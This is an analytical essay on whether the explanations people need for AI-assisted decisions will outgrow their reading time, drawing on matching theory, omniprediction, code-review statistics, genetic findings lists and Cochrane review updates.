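Asking also helps when the information is scattered among many people. Dobzinski and colleagues study a matching problem in which n people each want one of n goods from a private list, and they present it as a formal version of Hayek's argument for markets. In the simplest method, everybody names one random good from their list at the same time, and a planner assigns the goods. The result can fall short of the best matching by a factor of about √n, and no other method with a single round of similarly short messages does much better. With a million people, only about a thousand could end up with a good they wanted, even when it was possible to give everybody one.

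If people who missed out can try again for the remaining goods, the shortfall after k rounds is at most a factor of about n^(1/(k+1)), ignoring constants. For a million people, that is a factor of 100 after two rounds and 10 after five.

A kind of auction can get close to the best matching. Every good starts with a price of zero. In each round, everybody without a good randomly names one of the cheapest goods on their list. Each named good goes to one of the people who named it, its price rises by a small step, and any previous holder has to look again. People stop bidding for a good when its price reaches 1. The random choice matters because otherwise everybody might keep naming the same good. While many people are still looking, each round either raises many prices or at least halves the number of cheapest goods on many people's lists. Neither can go on for long, so the number of rounds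 grows only with the logarithm of n.

With price steps of 0.1, the method guarantees at least 80 percent of the best matching. For a million people, the proof allows for an average of up to 8,000 rounds, in which each person sends at most 160,000 bits. Reporting a whole list could take a million bits, so the method is only guaranteed to reduce what each person sends by a factor of about six. For a billion people, the limit is 360,000 bits each, compared with up to a billion for the whole list.

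The number of rounds has to keep growing, though. *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* (2015) proves that with any fixed number of rounds, the messages needed for a good matching grow as some power of n. A doctor who consults a single system with all the findings needs to ask only one question, as in the index problem. A panel of specialists, each with their own files, is more like the matching problem and may need more rounds of discussion as it grows.

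### 24,000 explanations a year

The one-bit answer in the index problem is only a recommendation, and a person needs time to take in an explanation. The doctor can ask the 20-bit question almost instantly, but might need five minutes to read the reply.

Somebody who works 2,000 hours a year and does nothing else can read

2,000 × 60 / 5 = 24,000

such explanations. Suppose this person now makes decisions at a rate of 1,000 a year, and the rate doubles every year. It will pass 24,000 after about four years and seven months, in the fifth year. Every explanation is as short as it was at the start, but the person can no longer read them all.

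Making explanations shorter only delays this. If an assistant halves the reading time, the person gains one year. Dividing the work among ten people gains a little over three years, and so does asking for an explanation of only one decision in ten. But if the number of decisions rose by 10 percent a year instead of doubling, the person would not reach the limit for 33 years. The argument that explanations add up to too much for one person therefore depends more on how fast decisions multiply than on how long each explanation is.

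### Deciding by rule

Deciding many cases at once can reduce the number of explanations needed. Suppose a hospital treats 5,000 patients with weak kidneys each year. Explaining every prescription would take about 417 hours. Instead, a committee of ten could study the evidence for four hours, or 40 hours of combined time, and adopt a rule. If 4 percent of patients don't fit the rule and need their own explanations, the total is about 57 hours in the first year and 17 in each later year.

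A rule that treats different patients alike gives worse results than deciding case by case. In the kidney example, prescribing drug A to everybody loses an average of 1.25 months of good health. A good rule can avoid such losses by making exceptions for differences that its writers foresaw. The rule "Drug A, unless a test shows that it builds up" loses nothing compared with deciding case by case, and it takes hardly any longer to explain.

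Unforeseen differences are the problem with rules of this kind. The British clinical guidelines in Dumbreck and colleagues' study, for example, can clash when a patient has two conditions. The committee might have to explain how its rule works alongside every other rule, which would bring back some of the growth in explanation that the rule was meant to prevent.

With rules, the number of explanations depends on how many kinds of decision there are, however often each arises. Rules therefore work well if AI mostly multiplies familiar choices, but help much less if it keeps producing unfamiliar ones, such as whether to test for a newly discovered gene. Rules also leave the explanation with the committee, so a doctor who simply follows them has only a recommendation.

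### One forecast for many decisions

Another approach is to give everyone the same summary and let them apply it to their own decisions. In the kidney example, that summary is the probability that drug A builds up. It is enough to choose a drug for both patients, even though one should switch at 37.5 percent and the other at 62.5 percent. It would also be enough for a thousand more patients with other thresholds.

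In *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions*, Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024) ask how many statistics a summary must contain for a person to choose a nearly optimal action for any decision in a given family. For a yes-or-no outcome, one probability is enough.

An outcome that can take many values is harder to summarise. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a retailer who sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price that changes daily. Suppose one shop always sells 50 items and another sells either none or 100, with equal chances, so both sell 50 on average. When the wholesale price is 30 cents, the first shop should stock 50 items and the second should stock 100, because each item there has a 50 percent chance of selling for $1. At 70 cents, the first should still stock 50, but the second should stock none. A retailer who knew only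 the average sales would have no reason to treat the two shops differently.

How many numbers are enough depends on the family of decisions. Here the outcome lies between 0 and 1, ε is the loss a person will tolerate from using the summary, and the last two rows leave out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Family of decisions | Numbers needed | With ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Any decision about a yes-or-no outcome | 1 | 1 |
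| Loss is the square of the error | 2 | 2 |
| Loss is convex in the outcome and never changes faster than the outcome does | about 1/ε^(2/3) | about 100 |
| Any loss that never changes faster than the outcome does | about 1/ε | about 1,000 |

The retailer's loss is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. None of these numbers depends on how many decisions people make. A million retailers with different wholesale prices could use the same hundred or so numbers.

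The evidence that the total stays small is good only when the decisions depend on a single uncertain quantity. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, study forecasts of several quantities at once. If each person's payoff is a weighted sum of the quantities, the forecast needs only one average for each, so ten quantities take ten numbers. For more complicated payoffs, the amount of data that their general method needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities. It grows much more slowly for some payoffs that economists often use, but it remains exponential when the quantities are complements and a person does only as well as the scarcest one allows. These are upper limits on one method's need for data, so they do not prove that a shared summary must be long.

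*Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for forecasts made from a patient's features, such as age and kidney function. It proves that for a yes-or-no outcome, one weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability, can serve a whole family of decisions. An earlier method combined about 1/ε² such sums, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. If the outcome has K possibilities, K − 1 sums are enough, or one per feature if that is fewer, and in the worst case no smaller number is enough. A forecast that distinguishes five diagnoses would need at most four sums.

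The guarantee is only that, for each decision, the forecast does at least as well as the best rule that uses a weighted sum of the features, with a limit on the size of the weights. If the features are two fair coin flips and the outcome depends on whether they match, such rules are useless, so a forecast could meet the guarantee and be useless too. Bateni and colleagues prove that a suitable forecast exists, but they don't show that a computer can always find it efficiently.

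A shared forecast is somewhere between a recommendation and an explanation. A doctor who knows that the chance of a build-up is 25 percent can see why drug A is better for both patients, but not why the chance is 25 percent. Still, once the doctor has learned what the number means, using it in the next decision takes only a few seconds. That saves much more attention than slightly shortening each explanation.

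### Code review

Software companies have detailed records of what happens when output grows faster than people can read it. Programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues can examine before adding them to the main program. For each one, someone must decide whether to accept the change, reject it or ask for revisions.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Total pull request volume rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

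| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If comments indicate careful reading, reviewers did no more of it than before, and they left the extra work to software or approved it quickly. This is what we would expect if reviewers have limited attention, and the change took less than a year.

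It is less clear that the company lost anything. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went into a program, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature for the same codebase. Perhaps many of the old reviews had never affected a decision. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and the gradual decline of code that nobody understands. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools, and their review figures are before-and-after comparisons.

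Other evidence suggests that the pressure is widespread but uneven. In a survey of 239 reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8 percent had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found much less change in the share of pull requests that people review. That share stayed at about 80 percent for pull requests without traces of AI and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the share fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

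The way people use AI also seems to matter. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged open-source pull requests by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, while those by AI alone received more attention. Evidence on how quickly AI-written changes are merged is mixed. A study by He and colleagues found that they took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, perhaps partly because people gave some agents easier tasks.

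Developers already ask AI for explanations. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 13 percent used it to decide which pull requests to look at first. The results do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of growing volume. But they are only correlations, and interviews suggested that teams may adopt AI review because they are already struggling.

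He and his colleagues recommend deciding by rule, in advance, which pull requests can go ahead without human review. The company had already begun to approve some changes automatically. Reviewers would then need to understand the rule and the exceptions, which is manageable as long as the number of exceptions does not also double every year.

### Counting different findings

Code review shows how many decisions reach people, but not how much their explanations overlap. A hospital's records could show that overlap for prescriptions. Researchers would go through a year's prescriptions in order, find a certificate for each, and keep a running count of the distinct findings needed. If the first 1,000 prescriptions needed 300 findings and the first 10,000 needed 350, most decisions would rely on the same findings. If the first 10,000 needed 3,000, the decisions would have very few findings in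 common.

The count must level off in any fixed file because the findings run out. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the exercise as the file grew, and include any new decisions the added findings created. They would also need to time the doctors, because counting explanations greatly exaggerates the burden if the tenth explanation involving the kidney study takes 30 seconds instead of five minutes.

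A trial in code review could show whether the explanations people now skip would have mattered. A company could randomly assign routine pull requests to AI review alone or to AI review plus a person who reads an explanation of the change, then count the serious defects over the following year. It should also ask developers to repair some of the code without AI help, because losing track of how a program works may cause no visible trouble until somebody has to fix it.

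## Whether finer choices give every finding a bearing on some decision

The number of findings a hospital needs also depends on how finely its doctors can adjust treatment, since a finding too small to decide between two drugs may still change the dose. Patients also differ in what they can afford and which side effects they will put up with, so a finding too small to matter to most of them may change the decision for one. With fine enough options and enough different people, perhaps every finding would change somebody's decision. Good's theorem guarantees that a free finding does no harm on average, but the benefit may be too small to notice.

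### Ten thousand break-even points

Suppose 10,000 people each decide whether to buy a treatment that prevents a complication. Without the treatment, each has the same probability p of getting the complication, and would lose 1 unit if it happened. The treatment's price varies across the group, spread evenly from 0 to 1 unit. A person who pays c gains p − c on average, so the treatment is worth buying if p is greater than c, and c is that person's break-even probability.

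Now a finding raises p from 0.300 to 0.301. Everyone with a break-even probability below 0.300 was already buying the treatment, and everyone above 0.301 still declines it. Only the people in between change their choice, and there are about ten of them. Each gains 0.301 − c, which averages 0.0005, so the total gain is

10 × 0.0005 = 0.005

If the complication costs $1,000, the ten people gain $5 between them. They gain so little because they were almost indifferent to begin with. In general, a finding that moves the probability by δ changes Nδ choices among N people and is worth Nδ²/2 in total:

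| Probability rises from 0.300 to | Choices changed | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.301 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 0.310 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.400 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.500 | 2,000 | 200 |

Almost any finding changes somebody's choice, as people who expect explanations to grow argue. Among a billion people, a shift of one in a hundred million would still change ten choices. But a shift ten times smaller is worth a hundred times less, so people lose very little when explanations leave out small findings. Few people would spend ten minutes reading about a finding to gain 50 cents.

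Each person's gain would be small even if prices weren't evenly spread. If all 10,000 people broke even at 0.3001, the finding would change everyone's choice, but each would still gain only 0.0009, or 90 cents. A small shift in probability is worth a lot to someone only if they have a lot at stake.

Small findings can add up, though. If 200 findings raise the probability by 0.001 each, it goes from 0.300 to 0.500, and together they are worth 200. Judged one at a time from 0.300, each would seem to be worth 0.005, or 1 for all of them, so an assistant that dismissed each as trivial would lose nearly the whole gain. Such a run would be unusual, because somebody whose probabilities are sound can't expect new findings to keep moving them in the same direction. If each finding were as likely to lower the probability as to raise it, all 200 would be worth 1 on average. A machine can guard against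 the unusual case by updating a running probability after every finding, however small. A tally of the studies would then be enough to explain the change.

### How many doses a doctor needs

Suppose a doctor can set a dose anywhere between 0 and 1. The ideal dose for the patient is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the harm is the square of the error. With no information, the doctor does best to choose 0.5, and the average harm is 1/12, or about 0.083. One bit could reveal whether the ideal dose is in the lower or the upper half, which lets the doctor choose 0.25 or 0.75. This halves the typical error and so removes three-quarters of the harm. Each further bit halves the error again, so after b bits the average harm is

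1 / (12 × 4ᵇ)

| Bits | Doses the doctor can choose from | Share of expected harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9999% |

A doctor with eight doses to choose from can do almost as well as one with 1,024.

Finer doses make more findings relevant. Suppose a finding moves the best estimate of the ideal dose by 0.001. A doctor who can set any dose will always adjust it, and will gain 0.000001 by doing so. A doctor with only eight doses will change the dose only when the estimate crosses the midpoint between two of them, which happens less than one time in a hundred, but will then gain about 0.000125. On average, the finding is worth nearly the same to both doctors. If they explained every adjustment, the doctor with the finer scale would have far more to explain, with almost no extra benefit to patients.

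The length of an explanation depends much more on the number of settings than on how finely each can be adjusted. If a choice has 100 independent settings and the harms add up, removing 98.4 percent of the harm takes three bits per setting, enough to pick one of eight positions, or 300 bits in all. Spending only three bits, one on each of three settings, would remove 2.25 percent. Going from eight positions to sixteen on every setting would take 100 more bits and remove only another 1.2 percent of the original harm. A patient who takes ten medicines therefore needs a longer explanation mainly because there are ten doses to set, and much less because the doctor can adjust each one precisely.

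The number of bits in a decision doesn't determine how many findings it requires. One blood test might supply all three bits for a dose, or the doctor might need a dozen studies to work out even which half of the range is right. The doses may not be independent either. If the same estimate of kidney function determines 40 of the 100 doses, the doctor has much less than 300 bits to learn. If the drugs interact, so that the ideal dose of one depends on the doses of the others, the doctor may have more to learn.

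### A third drug

Adding an option to an existing decision can make information less valuable, although De Lara proved that adding a separate decision never does. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that a new option makes every piece of information at least as valuable as before, whatever the person's initial beliefs, if and only if it displaces just one of the existing options as the best choice.

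He gives the example of a doctor treating an injured hand that may have a sprain, a simple break or a break in which the bone has moved. At first the doctor can do nothing or put the hand in a cast. If the doctor can also operate, surgery is best only when the doctor is confident that the bone has moved. It replaces one older option, so information becomes more valuable. If the new option is gentle exercises instead, they are best whenever the doctor is unsure whether the bone is broken, so they replace both older options over part of their range. A doctor undecided between doing nothing and using a cast used to benefit from even weak evidence, but can now prescribe exercises and ignore evidence too weak to change that choice.

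In the kidney example, drug A gives 10 months of good health, or 2 if it builds up, drug B gives 7, and the chance of a build-up is 25 percent. Now suppose the doctor can also prescribe drug C, a compromise that gives 9 months or 6, or drug D, which gives 2 months if A would not build up and 9 if it would. These are the values, in months, of two different studies:

| Drugs available | Study that settles whether A builds up | Study that moves the chance to 15 or 35 percent |
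|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.25 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| A, B and D | 1.75 | 0 |

Drug C makes the conclusive study less valuable, because the patient can now expect 8.25 months without the study instead of 8. But C makes the weak study worth about four days, since the doctor would choose A at 15 percent and C at 35 percent. Drug D doesn't change the doctor's present choice, and it makes the conclusive study more valuable. Whitmeyer shows more generally that if the option that is best on present knowledge stays best, new options can't make any information less valuable, because they add nothing to what the person can expect without that information. If a new option becomes the present choice, information may gain or lose value.

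For doses, this means that extending the range and adding finer steps affect the value of information differently. A dose halfway between two existing ones replaces each of them as the best choice in some cases, as drug C does, so it makes some information less valuable. A dose above the old maximum replaces only that maximum, and makes all information at least as valuable as before. Dividing a scale more finely therefore gives findings more chances to change the choice, but doesn't systematically make them more valuable.

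### Flat fields and narrow safe ranges

The value of a finding also depends on how much a worse choice lowers the payoff. In farming, the loss is often small. Pannell (2006) argues in *Flat Earth Economics* that even large departures from the best decision often make little difference to the payoff. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field earns $400 a hectare with 100 kilograms of fertiliser, and that the loss from using a different amount grows with the square of the error, reaching $100 if the farmer uses none. An error of 10 kilograms costs $1 and an error of 20 costs $4. If half the field would do best with 80 kilograms and the other half with 120, a farmer who spreads 100 everywhere loses only $4 a hectare. Soil maps and equipment for varying the amount across the field are worth having only if they cost less than $4 a hectare.

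Pannell concludes that information for refining management decisions is often worth little. He extends this to precision farming, the use of technology to adjust inputs closely, and finds that its benefits are often low too. Sensors may have become cheaper since 2006, which would make precision more affordable but wouldn't make the payoff more sensitive to input levels.

He also points out that a wide margin for error leaves farmers free to pursue aims that the calculation left out. The farmer could use 80 kilograms everywhere to keep fertiliser out of a nearby stream, and would lose an average of $8 a hectare. Because flat payoffs make precision less important, a finding on another subject, such as the stream, could change the choice more easily than another finding about the soil.

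In some medical decisions, a small correction can prevent a large harm. Lithium has a narrow safe range. Doctors usually aim for a blood level between roughly 0.6 and 1.0 millimoles per litre, and poisoning can begin at about 1.5. As a simplified example, suppose that exceeding a drug's safe limit causes 10 units of harm. Finding that the limit is 0.60 instead of 0.61 could spare a patient on a dose of 0.605 all 10 units. If harm were only the square of the error, correcting the dose by 0.005 would prevent 0.000025 units, which is 400,000 times less.

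Even when a small change in a choice greatly affects the outcome, the explanation needed to make that choice can be short. Dehydration, weak kidneys and some common painkillers all raise the level of lithium in the blood, so findings about any of them could matter. But a blood test measures their combined effect, and the doctor can usually adjust the dose without working out how much each contributed.

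Delay can also do serious harm. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) keeps a list of genes in which laboratories should report harmful variants whatever the patient came in for. *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025) explains why the college added the gene ABCD1. Variants in this gene can cause progressive brain damage, often from childhood. Doctors can miss the early signs, treatment works best early, and US regulators have approved gene therapy only for patients under 18. Such a finding changes the estimated risk far more than a move from 0.300 to 0.301 would. The disorder affects about one person in 4,000 by recent estimates, so a harmful variant raises a boy's risk enormously, although nobody yet knows how many people with such variants will become ill.

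### Tumours with a matching drug

In cancer genetics, some findings have become relevant to treatment decisions over time. Some drugs work mainly against tumours with a particular genetic alteration, which doctors call *actionable* because it points to a treatment. In *Quantifying the expanding landscape of clinical actionability for patients with cancer*, Suehnholz, Nissan and colleagues looked up 47,271 solid tumours in two versions of OncoKB, a database that matches alterations to drugs. The share of tumours with an alteration that predicts the response to a standard treatment was 8.9 percent according to the 2017 version and 31.6 percent according to the 2022 version. The tumours were the same both times, so the whole increase came from changes in the database.

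Counts from other patients are similar, so the increase is unlikely to be peculiar to one hospital. *From somatic variants towards precision oncology* cites a 2017 figure of 7.5 percent among 5,983 tumours, and *OKAIN* reports 35.5 percent among 10,194 tumours from Chinese patients, using a later version of OncoKB.

New drugs account for much of it. Horak and Fröhling (2024), in *Measuring progress in precision oncology*, describe the study as a survey of regulatory approvals of targeted cancer drugs. For example, *Clinical impact for advanced non-small-cell lung cancer patients* counts the alteration KRAS G12C as actionable only for patients tested from May 2021, when US regulators approved a drug against it. A patient tested a month earlier could have had the same alteration but no approved drug to match it. If doctors would give a new drug only after a positive test, the drug doesn't change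 the choice for untested patients, so by Whitmeyer's result it can only make the test more valuable.

This supports the view that explanations grow, since findings that nobody needed in 2017 had become reasons for treatment by 2022. But the study counts tumours with at least one such alteration, not how many findings each decision takes. A patient whose tumour has KRAS G12C may need only that finding to understand why the drug is an option. The relevant genes are also few. The version of OncoKB used in *Genetic Alteration Profiling of Chinese Lung Adenocarcinoma* held 5,670 alterations in 682 genes across 125 types of cancer, but only eight genes had a recommended drug for the most common kind of lung cancer. Donoghue and colleagues likewise observe that most alterations relevant to treatment occur in a fairly small subset of genes.

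The number of findings that bear on a decision depends heavily on how strong the evidence must be. In one analysis of 3,184 tumours, *From somatic variants towards precision oncology* finds that 9.9 percent of patients had an alteration matching a standard drug for their own cancer. Including drugs for other cancers, drugs in trials and preclinical evidence raises the figure to 94.1 percent. As in the break-even example, nearly everybody has a finding that could conceivably affect a decision, but far fewer have one that should clearly change it.

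### The genes everyone should hear about

The ACMG list is a better test of how much people need to be told, because it concerns findings that patients did not ask about. In 2013 the college published the first version, telling laboratories to report harmful variants in a defined set of genes even when the variants were unrelated to the reason for the test, according to Medical Xpress' *ACMG update to secondary findings gene list adds five genes* (2022). *Secondary Findings from Exome Sequencing of a Greek Cohort* gives the number of genes in each version through the one with 81, and Illumina's *Incidental (secondary) findings* gives 84 for the latest version, released in July 2025 (ACMG, 2025).

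One can use counts from Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), a catalogue of genes and inherited disorders, to compare the list with what geneticists know. *Hunting human disease genes* gives the 2013 count and *OMIM.org* the 2018 count. The 2022 count comes from the Genome Sequencing Program Coordinating Center's *Mendelian Traits by the Numbers* (2022), and the last comes from OMIM's statistics for January 2026.

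| Date of list | Genes on the ACMG list | Disorders with a known genetic cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 56 | more than 3,600 |
| 2016 | 59 | over 6,200 (2018) |
| May 2021 | 73 | |
| June 2022 | 78 | 5,908 (April 2022, narrower count) |
| 2023 | 81 | |
| July 2025 | 84 | 7,091 (January 2026) |

The list gained 28 genes in twelve years, while geneticists found the causes of roughly 3,500 more disorders. The proportional difference is smaller, since the list grew by half while the number of disorders with known causes about doubled. The doubling is approximate because the counting rules varied, as the lower figure for 2022 shows.

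The amount a doctor has to understand has probably grown even less. According to the table in Lee and colleagues' statement, the list has gained eleven genes since the 2021 version. Five cause dilated cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle, and three cause long QT syndrome, a disorder of heart rhythm. Both conditions were already on the list. A doctor who can care for patients with either one needs little extra explanation for another gene that causes it. Only the other three genes added a disorder new to the list.

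But the list also reflects policy. Lee and colleagues describe it as a minimum and aim to keep it short. For the 2025 version, the working group considered seven nominated genes and added three. The relevance of a finding in one gene, ABCD1, depended on what other screening was available. The group had turned the gene down for an earlier version, partly because babies in the United States could be tested for the disorder linked to it, then accepted it because not all states do the test.

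RUNX1 was one of the genes the group left off its list. In a study of families with harmful variants in this gene, 62 percent of the families had blood cancers. But the group found little evidence that regular blood counts help, and no guidelines for managing the condition. A frightening finding can matter little to a medical decision if the doctor has nothing useful to offer, although the patient might want to know about it. If somebody develops a way to prevent these cancers, the group could add RUNX1 to the list without any new discovery about the gene.

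Other organisations have made different choices. *Clinical whole‐exome sequencing results impact medical management* describes a laboratory that offered patients results from about 1,200 genes in addition to the 59 then on the ACMG list. Only 56 patients chose to receive such findings, and each set of genes produced one positive result, far too few to show which list was better. *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions* reports that the European Society of Human Genetics opposes routinely searching for secondary findings, while a French society has its own list. A committee with different priorities could therefore choose a number much larger or smaller than 84 from the same evidence.

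Far more genes matter once a patient is already ill. GeneDx (2026), a company that sells genetic tests, reports that 62 percent of its patients with a disease-causing finding (62,459 of 101,390) had one that could inform their care. The company counts anything from choosing a treatment to long-term monitoring as informing care, so the figure is weak evidence of how much patients gained. But it does suggest that a very large number of findings can matter to particular patients even when the list for everybody is short.

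Even then, a few genes may account for most of the actionable results. 23andMe's *More Than 1 in 10 People Receive Medically Actionable Genetic Results* (2026) covers nearly 6 million customers who received reports on 20 genes. About 635,000 of them had at least one actionable result, and more than 430,000 of the results came from two genes that affect blood clotting. Because 23andMe chose the 20 genes in advance, these figures can't show how common actionable findings are across the thousands of other genes.

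These figures don't show what would happen if AI multiplied discoveries by ten or a hundred. The number of disorders with known causes only doubled, and *GPAD* finds that the rate of new gene-disease discoveries fell substantially between 2017 and 2022.

### Separating new findings from new treatments

Researchers could look up each tumour that Suehnholz and colleagues studied in four versions of the database, combining the biological evidence of 2017 or 2022 with the drugs of either year. If most of the increase in patients with an actionable alteration disappeared when they put the 2017 drugs back, new treatments would be the main reason that findings became relevant. They should also count how many findings each treatment decision needs, because the share of patients with an actionable alteration could triple while the explanation for each patient remained one or two findings long.

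For inherited disorders, the count should not depend on a committee's policy. For each of the roughly 5,000 genes known to cause disease, researchers could estimate how much good health a person with a harmful variant would gain on average by learning about it. They could then count the genes for which this gain exceeds a fixed threshold, such as a day or a year, and repeat the count as knowledge grew. If the number above a year levelled off while the number above a day kept rising, more and more findings would be relevant, but few of the new ones would need explaining. If both numbers kept pace with discoveries, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that explanations will grow.

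The calculation would also have to include the findings below the mark, because many small gains could together be worth more than a few large ones. In the example of the 10,000 people, it would take 40,000 findings worth 0.005 each to match one that moved the probability from 0.300 to 0.500.

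## Whether new results keep changing decisions

A doctor can keep using the same explanation for a prescription until new results change the prescription. Each change requires another explanation, and even short ones add up. So it matters how often new findings do change decisions, as well as how many of them could. Medicine has the longest records of this because its research output has grown for decades and some researchers have later checked what the new studies changed.

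### Four years of new trials

In a systematic review, researchers gather every study they can find on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. They often combine the results into a single estimate, called a meta-analysis. Cochrane, an international network that produces these reviews, used to have a policy of updating each one every two years. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared the 1998 and 2002 versions of Cochrane's reviews. Two readers separately judged whether the conclusions had changed in substance.

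| | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Present in both 1998 and 2002 | 362 |
| Updated in between | 254 |
| Updated and gained new studies | 137 |
| Reached a changed conclusion | 23 |

Conclusions changed in 23 of the updated reviews, or 9 percent. All 23 were among the reviews that gained new studies, and they make up 17 percent of that group. So even when an update added new studies, the conclusion stayed the same about five times in six.

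More evidence on the main question can account for at most ten of the 23 changed conclusions. In eight of the other reviews, the change concerned an outcome other than the main one, and in one it concerned a subgroup of patients. In the remaining four, the reviewers had changed the question or the outcomes they examined. The main result crossed the line of statistical significance in eleven reviews, but seven of those kept their conclusions. This is roughly what one would expect from Moscarini and Smith's theorem, under which repeated evidence on one question soon loses its value.

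The evidence in these reviews grew slowly, though: the median review contained five studies in 1998 and six in 2002. French and colleagues found that conclusions changed more often where the evidence had grown more. In reviews whose conclusions changed, the margin of error on the main result shrank by an average of 44 percent, compared with 15 percent in the others. If machines multiplied the evidence on thinly studied questions by ten, more than 17 percent of conclusions might well change, at least at first.

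A later group of reviews showed a similar result. In *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (2018), Bashir, Surian and Dunn followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010. By June 2017, researchers had updated 293 of them, and 204 of the updates included a meta-analysis of a main outcome. Only 77 of the 204 added new trials, and eight reported a changed conclusion.

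The eight reviews took longer to update than the rest, with a median of 48 months instead of 33. This may be partly because a longer wait gives more trials time to appear. But anyone relying on one of these reviews probably had an out-of-date conclusion for part of that wait, and such delays can do harm even if conclusions rarely change.

### How long a conclusion lasts

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) got a much higher figure in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* because they asked a different question. They took 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published from 1995 to 2005, looked for later trials, and checked for signs that each review needed updating. These signs included a main result or death rate that gained or lost statistical significance, an estimated effect that changed by at least half, new information about harm, and a caveat that would affect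 what doctors do.

They found at least one such sign for 57 of the 100 reviews. Half of the reviews lasted 5.5 years or more without one, but 23 percent had one within two years, and 7 percent already had one when they were published.

Shojania and colleagues' figure of 57 percent is higher than the 9 percent French and colleagues found for several reasons. Shojania and colleagues searched for new trials themselves rather than relying on someone having updated the review. Their reviews came from a journal that selects research of practical importance to doctors. They also counted warning signs such as a change in statistical significance, which French and colleagues found often leaves the conclusion unchanged. The share of reviews for which new results should have changed what a doctor did probably lies between the two figures.

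The rate at which the signs appeared is useful in itself. If a review has the same chance of going out of date every year, and half survive 5.5 years, that chance is

1 − 0.5^(1/5.5) ≈ 12 percent a year

It implies that about 22 percent should go out of date within two years, which is close to the 23 percent observed. A doctor who relies on 50 such conclusions would then get about six warnings a year. Each conclusion usually lasts for years, but the doctor can expect some of the 50 to go out of date every year.

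If trials came ten times as fast and warnings rose in proportion, six warnings a year would become about 60, more than one a week. The increase would probably be smaller. Reviews that started with more than 13 studies went out of date at a little over half the rate of smaller ones, so the rate seems to fall as evidence builds up. But reviews about the heart and blood vessels, the field of the doctor choosing between drugs A and B, went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others.

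### Fifty-two more trials of aprotinin

Aprotinin is a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. Between 1987 and 2002, researchers ran 64 randomised trials to test whether it reduces the need for blood transfusions. By the twelfth, published in June 1992, the combined evidence showed that the drug cut the odds of needing a transfusion to about a quarter of what they were without it. The remaining 52 trials barely changed that figure, which was similar in every subgroup of patients.

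A doctor who stopped reading about aprotinin and transfusions in the summer of 1992 would have missed nothing useful. The researchers who ran the later trials often hadn't read the earlier ones. The typical report cited only a fifth of the earlier trials, and only seven of the 44 reports that could have cited the largest trial, which had 1,784 patients, did so. More findings accumulated because researchers overlooked existing ones, and an AI system that read all of them could have prevented much of this.

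The verdict on aprotinin changed after a trial known as BART compared it with two other drugs that reduce bleeding, tranexamic acid and aminocaproic acid. *A Comparison of Aprotinin and Lysine Analogues in High-Risk Cardiac Surgery* reports that the investigators randomly assigned 2,331 high-risk patients to one of the three drugs. Hébert, Fergusson and colleagues recount that the investigators stopped the trial early, after an interim analysis showed deaths rising from 4 percent to 6 percent, and that aprotinin left the world market in October 2007.

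The 52 extra trials could hardly have revealed this. They compared aprotinin with a placebo or with no such drug, so they couldn't show that another drug was safer. Most were also far too small. The median trial had 64 patients, or about 32 in each group. If the death rates were 4 percent and 6 percent, groups of that size would average 1.3 and 1.9 deaths, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

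Reassessment of aprotinin continued after 2007. *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk* reports that in February 2012 a European Medicines Agency committee reconsidered the drug and concluded that its benefits outweigh its risks for properly managed patients having heart bypass surgery and no other heart operation.

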